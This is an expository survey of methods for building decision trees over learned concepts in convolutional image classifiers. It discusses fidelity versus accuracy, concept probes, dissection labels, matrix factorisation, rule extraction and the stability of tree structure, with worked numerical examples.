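# Decision trees over learned concepts in convolutional image classifiers

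## What these trees are and what has to be shown about them

A decision tree over learned concepts represents an image classifier's decision as a short series of questions. Each question is about something the classifier has learned to detect, such as a wheel or a red throat, and the answers lead to a class. Researchers build these trees for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images accurately but give no reasons for their answers. Some trees describe an already trained network, while others become part of the network and make the prediction.

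A more common kind of explanation is the heatmap, which marks the image regions that mattered for the answer. An explainer on AIhub shows the weakness of heatmaps with two examples from a CNN trained on bird species. The network classified one photograph as "Eared Grebe" and the other as "Horned Grebe", and one of the answers was wrong, yet the two heatmaps look almost the same. A heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what it was, which a tree over concepts should add.

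### From pixels to a score for each class

A CNN slides small pattern detectors, called filters, over the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. A high sum means the pattern is present there. The grid of sums is the filter's feature map. The next layer slides its filters over these maps instead of over pixels, so later layers respond to patterns made of simpler patterns. Training sets all the weights, and no one specifies what each filter should detect.

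The last step matters most for trees. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a common arrangement. The network averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer over all positions, which leaves one number per filter. These numbers, F₁ to Fₙ, form the feature vector. For each class the final layer then computes a weighted sum,

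S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

where each class has its own weights. The result S is the class's logit, its raw score. A standard formula (exponentiate every logit, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a network has only two filters, one responding to wheels and one to faces, and a picture gives them the values 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights for "car" are 2 and −1, its logit is 1.7. If the weights for "person" are −1 and 3, its logit is −0.6. The probability of "car" is then about 0.91. These sums are easy to follow, but the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted had 1,024 filters in the last layer and 1,000 classes, so each logit was a sum of 1,024 terms, with over a million weights in all. A decision tree is meant to replace those sums with a handful of questions.

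### How a tree picks its questions

A decision tree starts from a single root node. Each inner node tests one property of the image and sends it down one of two branches, and each leaf at the bottom holds a class. The standard algorithm for growing such a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), described in full in *Decision Trees*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn. At each node, CART tries every feature and threshold, measures how mixed the classes are in the two resulting groups, and keeps the split that leaves them least mixed. It then repeats the search inside each group until the tree reaches a set depth or a group has too few images to split.

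The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity. If p is the share of a class in a group, the impurity is the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes. It is 0 when the group holds a single class and 0.5 when the group is split evenly between two classes. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes.

Take eight images, four of cars and four of people, with a starting impurity of 0.5. Two concepts compete for the root.

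| Concept | Where it fires | Impurity | Where it does not fire | Impurity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 4 cars, 1 person | 0.32 | 3 people | 0 | 0.2 |
| sky | 3 cars, 1 person | 0.375 | 1 car, 3 people | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For "wheel", the five images where the concept fires have an impurity of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and they make up five eighths of the total, so the score is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2. "Sky" only lowers the impurity to 0.375. The algorithm therefore puts "wheel" at the root, then looks for a second concept that separates the one person from the four cars.

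The algorithm works on a column of ones and zeros, so this arithmetic would be the same whatever the column was called. The name "wheel" comes from outside the algorithm.

CART is also greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step and never revises it. It is unstable too. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. A new sample of photographs might therefore put a different concept at the root even though the network has not changed, which is a good reason not to assume that the root is the concept that matters most to the network.

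### Why the nodes are not pixels

CART also runs on raw pixels, with tolerable results on simple images. The usual test case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports a test error of 5.69% for a pixel tree with 75 nodes, and around 10% for a more readable one with 33. A tree grown on the features of a small CNN was much smaller and more accurate.

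In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree in which each node applies a learned filter to the whole image and sends the image down both branches with different probabilities. The tree reached 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when they trained it on the true labels alone, and 96.76% when they added a CNN's predictions to the training targets. The CNN reached 99.21%. Some nodes are readable, such as one that separates 3 from 8 by checking the two areas where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8.

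Digits are an easy case, though, because they sit in the middle of a blank background at roughly one size. In photographs, the same pixel may fall on a car's bonnet in one picture and on a cloud in the next. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) adds that images of a single class follow many different paths, so listing one image's path explains little. A filter's averaged response is much less sensitive to where a wheel is in the frame. This is why builders use learned features as nodes, although those features don't come with names.

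### Copying the network or taking over its decision

A surrogate tree is fitted to copy the outputs of a trained network. In the arrangement *Concept Tree* (2019) describes, the network still does the classifying and the tree only provides explanations. An early example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN relabels the training examples with the network's outputs and, where a deep node has too few examples, generates more for the network to label. A built-in tree, by contrast, is part of the model, and the leaf an input reaches gives the model's prediction.

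Two percentages describe how well a tree does. Accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the network. In the eight-image example, if the one person who set off "wheel" is a cyclist, a tree with a single split ("car" if there is a wheel, otherwise "person") gets seven of the eight right. Its fidelity is eight out of eight if the network also mistakes the cyclist for a car, but seven out of eight if the network labels every image correctly.

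Either accuracy or fidelity can be higher. On heart-disease records Craven and Shavlik measured 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity, while on a set of DNA sequences they measured 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity. A tree's accuracy and fidelity can differ only on images that the network gets wrong, so the difference is never larger than the network's error rate. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) sets out to explain a bird classifier that was right on 97.75% of images, so the two figures can differ by at most 2.25 points. When a network is this accurate, a tree's high accuracy looks like evidence of fidelity even if the tree copies none of the network's mistakes. The paper's surrogate tree had an average fidelity of 78.71%, so it disagreed with the network on roughly one image in five.

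Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that whether to aim for accuracy or fidelity depends on the purpose, and that the two purposes conflict. On an image that the network gets wrong, a tree can match the network or the truth, but not both. Somebody who wants to replace the network with something readable should aim for accuracy. Somebody who wants to understand the network should aim for fidelity, and should not be pleased if the tree is more accurate than the network, because such a tree no longer shows how the network works. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, applies the argument to newer systems and holds that there is no coherent halfway point. That seems right about what to optimise, but reporting both numbers does no harm and tells the reader more than reporting one.

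The kind of tree a builder can make depends on whether they may retrain the network and whether concept labels exist, meaning that people have marked concepts such as wheels and skies in a set of images.

- If the network must stay as it is and labels exist, the builder can train a small detector for each concept on the network's internal responses, as Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) did in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*. The labelled images need not be the ones the network has to classify.
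- If the network must stay as it is and there are no labels, an algorithm can break the responses down into recurring patterns and show each pattern through sample images, which is the route Mutahar and Miller took.
- If retraining is possible, the builder can push each filter towards a single object part before growing the tree, as Zhang and colleagues do in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018). Other designs put a tree over groups of classes in place of the final layer, or have the nodes compare image patches with learned examples.
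- If retraining is possible and labels exist, the builder can also make the prediction pass through a list of named concepts.

### Three claims

Anyone who presents a finished tree as an explanation makes three claims, usually together, and each needs its own evidence: that the tree decides as the network does, that each node label (the word or picture shown to the reader) correctly describes its node, and that having the tree benefits the reader.

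Fidelity supports only the claim that the tree decides as the network does. Changing the label "wheel" to "banana" would not change the fidelity, because the labels aren't used to calculate it. The claim is true by construction for a built-in tree, because the tree makes the decision, though using one may reduce accuracy. But a CNN still computes the answer at each node, and that computation is as opaque as before.

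A node can also have a clearly worded label and still give wrong answers. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) showed this in *MYOPIA* with three older vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words and are not CNNs of the kind described here. A language model wrote trees of plain questions, a person corrected them, and the vision-language models answered the questions one node at a time. Every path in these trees is easy to read, but in all 12 combinations of model and dataset this method was less accurate than asking for the class directly. On handwritten digits, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 34.6%. The method did worse partly because the models answered the node questions better from the name of the class than from the image, by 9.5 to 13.8 points on average. One wrong answer near the root then rules out the correct class for good.

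Craven and Shavlik found it hard to measure how well readers understand a tree, so they counted its nodes and symbols instead. On protein-coding DNA, their tree had 10 internal nodes, while one grown by a standard algorithm had 155. A reader will learn little from 155 nodes, so the count is useful, but a small tree can still mislead. Mutahar and Miller went further and asked people to predict the network's answers while looking at the explanation.

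### A concept in the network, or a name put on it

The claim about labels is the hardest to settle. If a node is marked "wheel", the tree may have revealed a concept of a wheel that the network relies on, or the network may be doing something else to which a person or a program has attached the nearest available word.

The case that the concepts are really there starts with how filters behave. Zhou and colleagues expect each filter in the last layer to respond to some visual pattern, and they cite earlier work in which filters learned to detect objects without being given their locations. Their own network, trained only on class labels, located objects with an error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of a network trained on marked locations. So the responses do fall on the right things, but this doesn't show that one filter stands for one part that a person could name. The trees often look sensible,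 too. In the tree that Chyung and colleagues grew, a wheel leads to "car", and an eyebrow without a wheel leads to "person". They conclude that the nodes show which concepts are significant to the network.

Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to give up on explaining a network unit by unit. What one hidden unit contributes depends on all the other units in its layer, and a network can make reliable decisions by adding up a very large number of weak regularities, none of which need correspond to a word. A concept may still be spread over many filters, and the detectors of Chyung and colleagues do combine many responses. But a detector trained to find wheels shows only that the network contains information about wheels, not that the final layer uses it.

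CART can choose only among the concepts it is given. If "sky" had been the only candidate for the eight images, it would have become the root, and nothing in the tree would have shown that other concepts were missing. *Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that low fidelity may mean the network uses information outside the listed concepts. High fidelity is only limited evidence that the network uses the concepts in the tree, because wheels, headlights and tarmac tend to appear in the same photographs, and a tree built on any of them might copy the network about equally well.

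Painting out the wheels should lower the logit for "car" if the network relies on wheels, but barely change it if the network relies on tarmac. Tests of labels build on differences like this. A builder can force the model to use a score called "wheel" by making the prediction pass through it, but the score might still measure wheels together with whatever else helps to identify a car.

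## Fitting a tree to concepts read out of a finished network

Even when the network must stay unchanged, a builder can record its internal activations and fit a surrogate tree to them in four steps.

1. Choose a layer, run a set of images through the network and save the layer's responses, its activations.
2. Turn the activations for each image into a short row of concept scores.
3. Save the class that the network predicts for each image. The true labels play no part.
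4. Fit a shallow tree that predicts the saved classes from the concept scores, and measure its fidelity on images that took no part in the fitting.

Let m(x) be the class the network gives image x, a(x) the network's activations at the chosen layer, and f the function that turns activations into concept scores. The tree T should satisfy T(f(a(x))) = m(x) for as many images as possible. The network still has to compute a(x) for every new image, so the tree replaces only the layers after the chosen one. If the chosen layer is the last convolutional layer, the tree usually replaces the averaging and the weighted sum for each class. If it is an earlier layer, the tree also has to replace the convolutional layers that follow it.

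The methods differ mainly in f, the way they get from activations to concepts.

### Detectors trained on labelled images

Chyung and colleagues trained one detector for each named concept. They used ResNet50, a common CNN with four main blocks of layers, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They trained a new final layer on a small set of everyday photographs and froze the other layers. The full set has 6,899 pictures in eight classes, and a smaller version has 3,499 pictures of flowers, dogs, cars and people.

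The concepts came from BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images in which people have marked materials, colours, scenes and so on. It has 1,189 labels, but Chyung and colleagues dropped every concept with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left about 200. Most labels mark individual pixels, so the researchers tagged a whole image with a concept if any of its pixels carried the label. For each concept they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the concept is present. Half of its training images contained the concept, so guessing would score 50%. They discarded probes that scored below 75% on validation images.

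The third block of ResNet50 gave the best probes, with an average accuracy of 84.4%. The five most accurate probes all detected colours, such as black, grey and white, and probes for concepts like sky, building and head also did well. Concepts with more labelled examples in BRODEN generally scored higher, so the ranking partly reflects the amount of labelled data. A tree of depth five, fitted to the retained probes' outputs on the four-class set, agreed with the network on 91.34% of images. Deeper trees on the same layer did hardly any better.

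That is a good result for a small tree, although depth five still allows up to 31 questions to separate four very different classes. The tree also uses activations from the third block, which pass through another block before they reach the network's final layer. A concept that is easy to read at the third block may be gone by the end of the fourth.

The method works on any CNN, and fitting the tree takes a few seconds once the activations are available. Chyung and colleagues suggest using it to look for bias, since a concept that should be irrelevant may appear in a node. The origin of its labels is also clear, because people marked the examples that define a concept such as "wheel" before anyone fitted a tree. However, the tree can use only the concepts labeled in BRODEN.

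### Names attached to filters after the tree is grown

Jia, Lin and colleagues, in *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work in the opposite order. Their system, CNN2DT, splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, fits a tree to the classifier alone, and only then looks for names for what the nodes test. Before this step, a typical node is labelled "Neuron (28) <= 46.5589", which doesn't tell a reader what it tests. In their example, 71 images reach this node, 35 of them from one class and 24 from another.

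For the names they use network dissection, a method that compares the region M where a feature responds with the regions L that people have labelled in a set of images. The comparison is intersection over union:

IoU = area of overlap between M and L ÷ area that M and L cover together

The feature takes the name of the concept with the highest score. Suppose a feature responds on 100 pixels, of which 40 fall on an eye that covers 60 pixels and 50 fall on a muzzle that covers 300. The score for "eye" is 40/120, or 0.33, and the score for "muzzle" is 50/350, or 0.14. The node label becomes "eye", even though more of the response lies on the muzzle. The tests of node labels examine how far such labels can be trusted.

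The names are assigned last, so they don't affect the tree's splits. A clear advantage over probes is that every node tests a quantity the network's own classifier receives. But the name on a node is only the best match in a labelled collection. Jia and colleagues list this dependence on the collection among the system's limitations, along with neurons that have several meanings and neurons with no interpretable meaning.

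They applied CNN2DT to VGG16, an older CNN, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They report an accuracy of 89.5% and a fidelity of 75%, so the tree and the network disagreed on a quarter of the images. Mutahar and Miller also say that the structure of CNN2DT's trees is unstable when the number of training images changes. This instability matters more than it would for an ordinary classifier because the tree's structure is what explains the network.

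### Clusters of image segments

Probes and dissection both need images with labelled concepts. Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021) tried to avoid the need for these labels in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*. Their method, ACDTE, also builds a separate tree for each image it explains, so each tree only has to match the network on images similar to that one.

To explain one photograph, ACDTE draws 1,000 random images from the scene dataset ADE20K and keeps the 100 whose activations are closest to the photograph's. A separate network, DeepLabv3+, cuts these images into segments. ACDTE enlarges each segment to full size, runs it through the classifier and groups segments with similar activations using k-means clustering. It drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few images, and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. Then it trains a yes-or-no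 detector for each concept, much as Chyung and colleagues did, and fits a tree to the 100 images.

In one example, the tree classifies a picture as a coast because it contains "mountain" and "sea". The method also searches the tree for a counterfactual, the path to a different class that requires the fewest changes. Without "sea", the class becomes "snowy mountain" if the picture contains "tree" and "highway" if it doesn't. Elshawi and colleagues read these alternatives off the decision tree, without painting out the sea and running the network again, so the counterfactuals describe the network only as well as the tree does. On the project's website, DataSystemsGroupUT's *ACDTE*, another tree classifies a picture as a bathroom because it contains a sink but no mountain or bed. Without the sink, the class becomes "living room", which reflects the tree's short list of concepts more than the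 features of living rooms.

Elshawi and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet50 network on 1,000 images from 30 classes of scene. At depth 10 the fidelity was 0.87, measured by the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. But they measured it on the same 100 images used to fit each tree, and a tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves, more than one for each image. Agreement on the explained image is better evidence, because that image came from a different collection. The tree gave the network's answer for 91% of the explained images.

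The website also compares trees built on concepts with trees built directly on the activations. The concept trees matched the network on 93.7% of their training images and the activation trees on 89.3%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, reached 97.6% on the concepts. Reducing the activations to concepts therefore did not lower individual trees' agreement with the network, at least on the training images.

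To check that the concepts mattered, Elshawi and colleagues removed the ten with the tightest clusters and rebuilt the trees. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 75.3%, so the trees depended on those concepts. The experiment can't show whether the network also depended on them, because the network's activations stayed the same.

They also ran two checks with 30 people. In the first, 87% picked the segments of a real cluster over a random set as the more meaningful group, so the clusters do look coherent. In the second, 85% on average picked ACDTE's top concept over three random ones as the main contributor to a prediction. This is weaker evidence about the network, because someone who sees a street scene and the word "street" can choose the most street-like segment without knowing how the network works.

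The DeepLabv3+ model had already learned from ADE20K's human labels to separate beds from walls and mountains from sky, so tidy clusters of beds may result as much from its segmentation as from the network being explained. Mutahar and Miller add that the detectors are additional models to tune and evaluate, and they prefer to get concepts by factorising the activations.

### Recurring patterns in the activations

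Their method, TreeICE, starts at the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. Suppose the layer has c filters and each feature map has h × w positions. Every position in every image then gives a row of c numbers, one per filter. For n images, these rows form a matrix A with n × h × w rows and c columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ SD

Each row of D is a concept, represented as a fixed pattern of filter responses. Each row of S gives the amount of every concept at one position. The algorithm searches for the S and D that minimize the difference between A and SD. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so concepts can't cancel each other out when they are added together.

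For example, with three filters, two concepts might have the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). If the filters respond with (4, 3, 3) at some position, the concept scores there are 2 and 1, because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). A method that gives each filter its own name would miss that the middle filter contributes to both concepts.

TreeICE then averages each concept's scores over all positions. If the first concept scores 2 at one of four positions and 0 elsewhere, the tree receives 0.5, the same value as if the concept scored 0.5 at all four. The tree therefore can't distinguish a small, vivid throat patch from a slight tint over the whole bird.

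For a new image, D stays fixed and the method computes only the image's concept scores. Each node shows the five images that score highest on its concept, with the relevant region highlighted, and its branches are labelled "Similar" and "Not Similar". The factorisation gives each concept a number and example images, and people then describe the concept in words. In one tree, a Canada Warbler follows the "Similar" branch at "Concept 9", which Mutahar and Miller describe as a yellow body.

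They tested the method on a standard set of bird photographs, using 4 to 14 species at a time and 5 to 30 concepts, and averaged the results over ten groups of species for each setting. Making the tree deeper helped up to about 10 levels and made little difference after that. Adding concepts helped up to about 15. Over all settings, the tree's average fidelity was 78.71%, compared with 88.93% for a linear model on the same concepts.

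With only five concepts, though, the linear model's fidelity dropped sharply, and it dropped more as the number of species grew, down to 20% or less. The tree's fidelity never fell below 50%.

Both results make sense once it is clear what the linear model is. Mutahar and Miller didn't train it but took its weights from the network. If F is the network's feature vector and s the row of pooled concept scores, averaging A ≈ SD over all positions gives F ≈ sD. A class with weights w then has the logit

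F · w ≈ s · (Dw)

so Dw lists the weight of each concept for that class. In the example above, a class with filter weights (1, 0, −1) gives the first concept a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −3. The linear model is the network's own last step, minus whatever the factorisation failed to capture. With five concepts it failed to capture a lot.

A tree has to reproduce that sum using thresholds. Suppose an image is assigned to one species whenever that species' concept scores higher than a rival's. CART tests one score at a time, so it cannot compare the two scores directly and has to approximate the rule with a staircase of splits. Lack of data probably also accounts for some of the ten-point gap. The training set has about 30 images per species, so a tree for ten species had roughly 300 to learn from.

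Nodes can instead test combinations of features. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) place a tree after the convolutional layers, and each node tests a weighted sum of a few features. Such a node could compare two scores directly, but the reader would then have to interpret a small formula at every node.

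Because a tree with single-concept nodes has lower fidelity, the case for it has to rest on being easier for people to understand. Mutahar and Miller found their tree more interpretable than the linear model in a user study. *ConceptTree* (2026), which explains a robot's manipulation decisions rather than image classes, compares a tree with a sparse linear model on the same concepts and concludes that the tree gives a more localised path for diagnosing each step. But the comparison favours the tree because it counts the concepts along individual paths for the tree and all the non-zero weights in the whole model for the linear classifier.

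### Filters switched on or off

Another group of methods reduces each filter to a single yes or no. In *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a filter is "on" if its total response to an image exceeds its average over the training images. "On" therefore means "more than usual", which isn't quite the same as the pattern being present. ERIC grows a tree on these on/off values, using an algorithm similar to C4.5, a relative of CART, and turns each path into a rule. It then merges rules where it can. For example, if A and B together lead to C, and A without B also leads to C, the two rules become "A leads to C".

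Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 on each of the ten three-class combinations of five road-scene classes and extracted rules for each. The best setting used the last convolutional layer and a tree depth of five. With these settings, validation accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.1 points (desert road, forest road and highway) to 20.8 (driveway, forest road and street). Rules from earlier layers were generally worse. Chaining rules across several layers reduced accuracy further, and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

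The most accurate set of rules, which separated desert roads, forest roads and streets, had 25 rules and used 33 of the layer's 512 filters. Townsend and colleagues named filters by hand after looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. With these names, the first rule classifies a scene as a street if it has a crowd and no grass. They point out that this rule is sensible only for a network that has had to recognise just these three scenes. Some filters were hard to name. One became "grey", and another, whose top images had little in common beyond something in the middle of the picture, became "TreesMisc".

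They defend the rules by arguing that they approximate the network whatever the filters are called. That is true, and a good reason to separate choosing nodes from naming them. They also suggest that an unnamed filter may have picked up a regularity that people haven't noticed, and that extracted rules could help find such cases. But a rule about filter 269 doesn't yet explain the network's decisions to someone who doesn't know what that filter responds to. Three test images that the network and the rules misclassified in the same way are better evidence that the rules approximate the network. One showed a forest with people and no grass, which both called a street. Shared mistakes are harder to explain by coincidence than shared correct answers, though three selected examples are weak evidence.

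In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replaced the tree with a rule learner that produces general rules with exceptions. They compared their results with the published figures for ERIC. "Size" is the total number of conditions, and the network accuracy comes from their own experiments.

| Classes | Network accuracy | ERIC fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
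| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.89 | 52 | 0.93 | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.82 | 118 | 0.85 | 49 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.65 | 171 | 0.67 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.39 | 208 | 0.46 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73 | 626 | 0.75 | 418 |

With ten kinds of room, both systems match the network's output less than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes require more filters, and that each filter loses information when it becomes a switch. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since fidelity is much higher on the 43 traffic signs than on the ten rooms. The similarity of the rooms may also contribute, because a home office and an office share most of their furniture, and the network itself had trouble telling the rooms apart. Rules improve on ERIC's trees more in size than in fidelity, which suggests that the loss of fidelity comes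 mainly from turning filters into switches.

NeSyFOLD names its filters automatically from ADE20K's labelled regions, and a filter can have several names, such as "cabinets1 door1". Padalkar and colleagues checked these labels by eye and found them correct more often when filters were allowed more names. This result was almost guaranteed, because they counted a label as correct if any one of its names fitted.

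Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a successor in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. They also attribute the loss of accuracy to turning filters into switches after training. To fix this, they change how the network learns, which isn't possible when the network is finished. The size of the rules remains a concern in newer work, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that people understand far less of a rule set as it grows.

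### Features from sparse autoencoders

A newer way to find the features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent an activation vector with a few features from a long list and to reconstruct the vector from them. It serves a similar purpose to the factorisation in TreeICE, but it can have many more features because only a few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are used because, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a network may represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as directions that each involve many neurons.

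*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, image models that do not rely on convolution. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) comes closest to the trees described here. It extracts a set of rules, rather than a tree, from a vision transformer, using a sparse layer of concepts inspired by these autoencoders.

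A builder could give such features to CART. The tree would be more likely to find a feature with one clear meaning, but it would also have many more candidates at every node, and so more near-ties between them.

### Different trees with the same fidelity

Near-ties are a problem for all these methods. If "headlight" had fired on the same five images as "wheel" in the earlier example, either concept could have become the root. Both trees would have the same fidelity, but they would give the reader different accounts of which concepts the network relies on. Near-ties also help explain CART's instability, since a slightly different sample can change which split is chosen and, with it, every split below.

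Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, argue that variation between repeated fits matters less if the tree replaces the model, because the tree is then the true account of each prediction even if its structure is partly due to chance. But if the tree is meant to explain another model, someone who repeats the procedure should get the same tree.

Their remedy, like TREPAN's, is to have the original model label extra examples. At each node, their method compares the best split with every alternative and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would prefer the alternative. If the total is too high, it generates more examples. When a comparison based on n examples has a p-value of p, the number needed to bring it down to α is about

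n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose 1,000 examples give p = 0.2 and the target is 0.05. The node then needs about 3,800 examples. If p = 0.4, it needs about 42,000. The cost of a near-tie rises so steeply that the method sets an upper limit and, when it reaches the limit, accepts the current best split.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker worked with tables of data, such as answers to a medical questionnaire, and generated new rows from a statistical model of the existing ones. This method can't produce realistic photographs, but unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, and the network can label them. A typical TreeICE experiment uses 300 bird pictures per tree, so the lower nodes are unlikely to be stable.

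Better search is another possible remedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that existing solvers for optimal trees could copy a network if they were given the network's outputs in place of the true labels. Such a solver would avoid the mistakes CART makes by choosing splits greedily, but it would still have no basis for choosing between two equally good concepts.

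A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss the part of a network's behaviour that makes it more accurate than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model.

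These were numerical predictions and linear surrogates, so the figures don't carry over to trees, though the lesson probably does. The 8.66% of images on which the tree of Chyung and colleagues disagreed with ResNet50 may be the difficult ones, which people would most want explained. A useful check is to fit a second tree to the true labels, using the same concepts. Mutahar and Miller did this, and the second tree's accuracy, 78.67%, was almost the same as the first tree's fidelity. But their network was so accurate that this similarity is weak evidence of whether the first tree had learned anything specific to the network.

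### Concepts that are readable but unused

The success of colour probes shows only that the network carries information about colour, not that it uses this information to classify images. If most of the flowers in a set are red, a "red" node will help the tree copy the network's predictions even if the network recognises flowers by their petals.

The risk depends on the layer. A probe on an intermediate block may pick up information that later layers discard, while a tree on the last convolutional layer at least uses quantities that enter the final sum. TreeICE allows a simple check because Dw gives the weight of each concept for each class. If a node separates two species by a concept that has nearly the same weight for both, the final layer isn't using that concept to tell them apart.

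A concept's example images can look convincing even if the concept has no influence on the network's output. The aircraft study makes this point about the top images for a sparse autoencoder's features, and recommends changing a feature to see whether the output changes. The same caution applies to a cluster of beds or five pictures of yellow birds.

Defenders of surrogate trees can fairly argue that a tree quickly shows which concepts are worth testing this way. Townsend and colleagues make that case for ERIC, which reduced 512 filters to a few dozen worth inspecting. A surrogate tree doesn't need to be right about every node if it is only used to choose what to test.

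### Errors in the concept scores

A wrong concept score can send an image down the wrong branch, and a 75% accuracy cut-off for probes allows many wrong scores. Suppose a concept appears in 100 out of 1,000 images and its probe is right 75% of the time, whether or not the concept is there. The probe fires on 75 of the 100 images that contain the concept and on 225 of the 900 that don't, so only one in four images on its "yes" branch shows the concept. Training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples hides this problem because the concept is no longer rare in the training set.

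The tree may still have high fidelity, because CART splits on the probe's outputs even if they are wrong. If a "wheel" probe also fires on roads, that error may help the tree predict when the network outputs "car", but it also makes "wheel" a less accurate label for the node.

Random labeling errors do less damage than systematic ones. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that predict named concepts from a finished network's activations and then predict the class from those concepts. It proves that wrong concept labels in the training data make such a model unfaithful only if the errors correlate systematically with the network's features. Otherwise, the errors can cancel out during training. This is somewhat reassuring for builders who rely on automatic labels, but errors like "wheel" on roads don't cancel, because roads have features of their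 own.

Chyung and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no probes with graded scores, so that an uncertain answer doesn't count as a definite one. A stricter cut-off would also help, but it would shrink the vocabulary. Neither change would show how well a probe trained on BRODEN performs on the photographs the tree has to sort, because those photographs have no concept labels. The builder could find out by labelling a few hundred of them by hand, starting with the concept at the root, where an error affects the most images.

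## Training filters to respond to single object parts and grouping them into a tree

An ordinary filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, which makes it hard to name. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* first retrains the network to make each filter in its last convolutional layers respond to one object part. It then builds a tree that shows how much each part contributed to a prediction. The tree is a surrogate because the network still makes the prediction, and it explains the retrained network rather than the original one.

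Unlike the trees described so far, this one covers a single category, such as "bird", and doesn't split images by yes-or-no questions. Each node represents a group of bird pictures that the network recognised for similar reasons, and the nodes below it represent smaller groups with more specific reasons. The paper calls such a shared set of reasons a decision mode. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, state that the tree is not designed for classification.

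They also describe a fault that a breakdown by part could reveal. A network that detected lipstick on faces relied on features outside the mouth, so covering the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the network's score.

### Rewarding a filter for responding in one place

The training method comes from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wu and Zhu, and needs no labelled parts. It adds a term called the filter loss, which rewards mutual information between a filter's feature map and the location of a part. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high when the map points clearly to one location or clearly to none.

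A feature map of n × n cells has n² possible locations. Each has a template, a grid of the same size with its highest value at that location and lower values further away, down to a negative minimum. One more template is negative everywhere and stands for images without the part. The fit between a map x and a template T comes from multiplying matching cells and adding up the products:

p(x | T) = exp(Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ) / Z

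where Z makes the values add up to 1 over all the training images. The loss for one filter is then

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) log [p(x | T) / p(x)]

with the first sum over templates and the second over feature maps.

For a 3 × 3 map, the template for the centre has, apart from a constant factor, 1 in the middle, −1/3 in the four cells beside it and −1 in the corners. A map with a single response of 6 in the middle has a fit of 6 to this template. If the filter responds with 3 in the middle and 3 in one corner, the fit is 3 − 3 = 0, and the fit to the template for that corner is also 0. The loss penalises the second map because its response is split between two locations.

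Zhang and colleagues show that minimising the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and about where the part is. They assume that a pattern which repeats across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, so an animal's left and right eyes may need separate filters.

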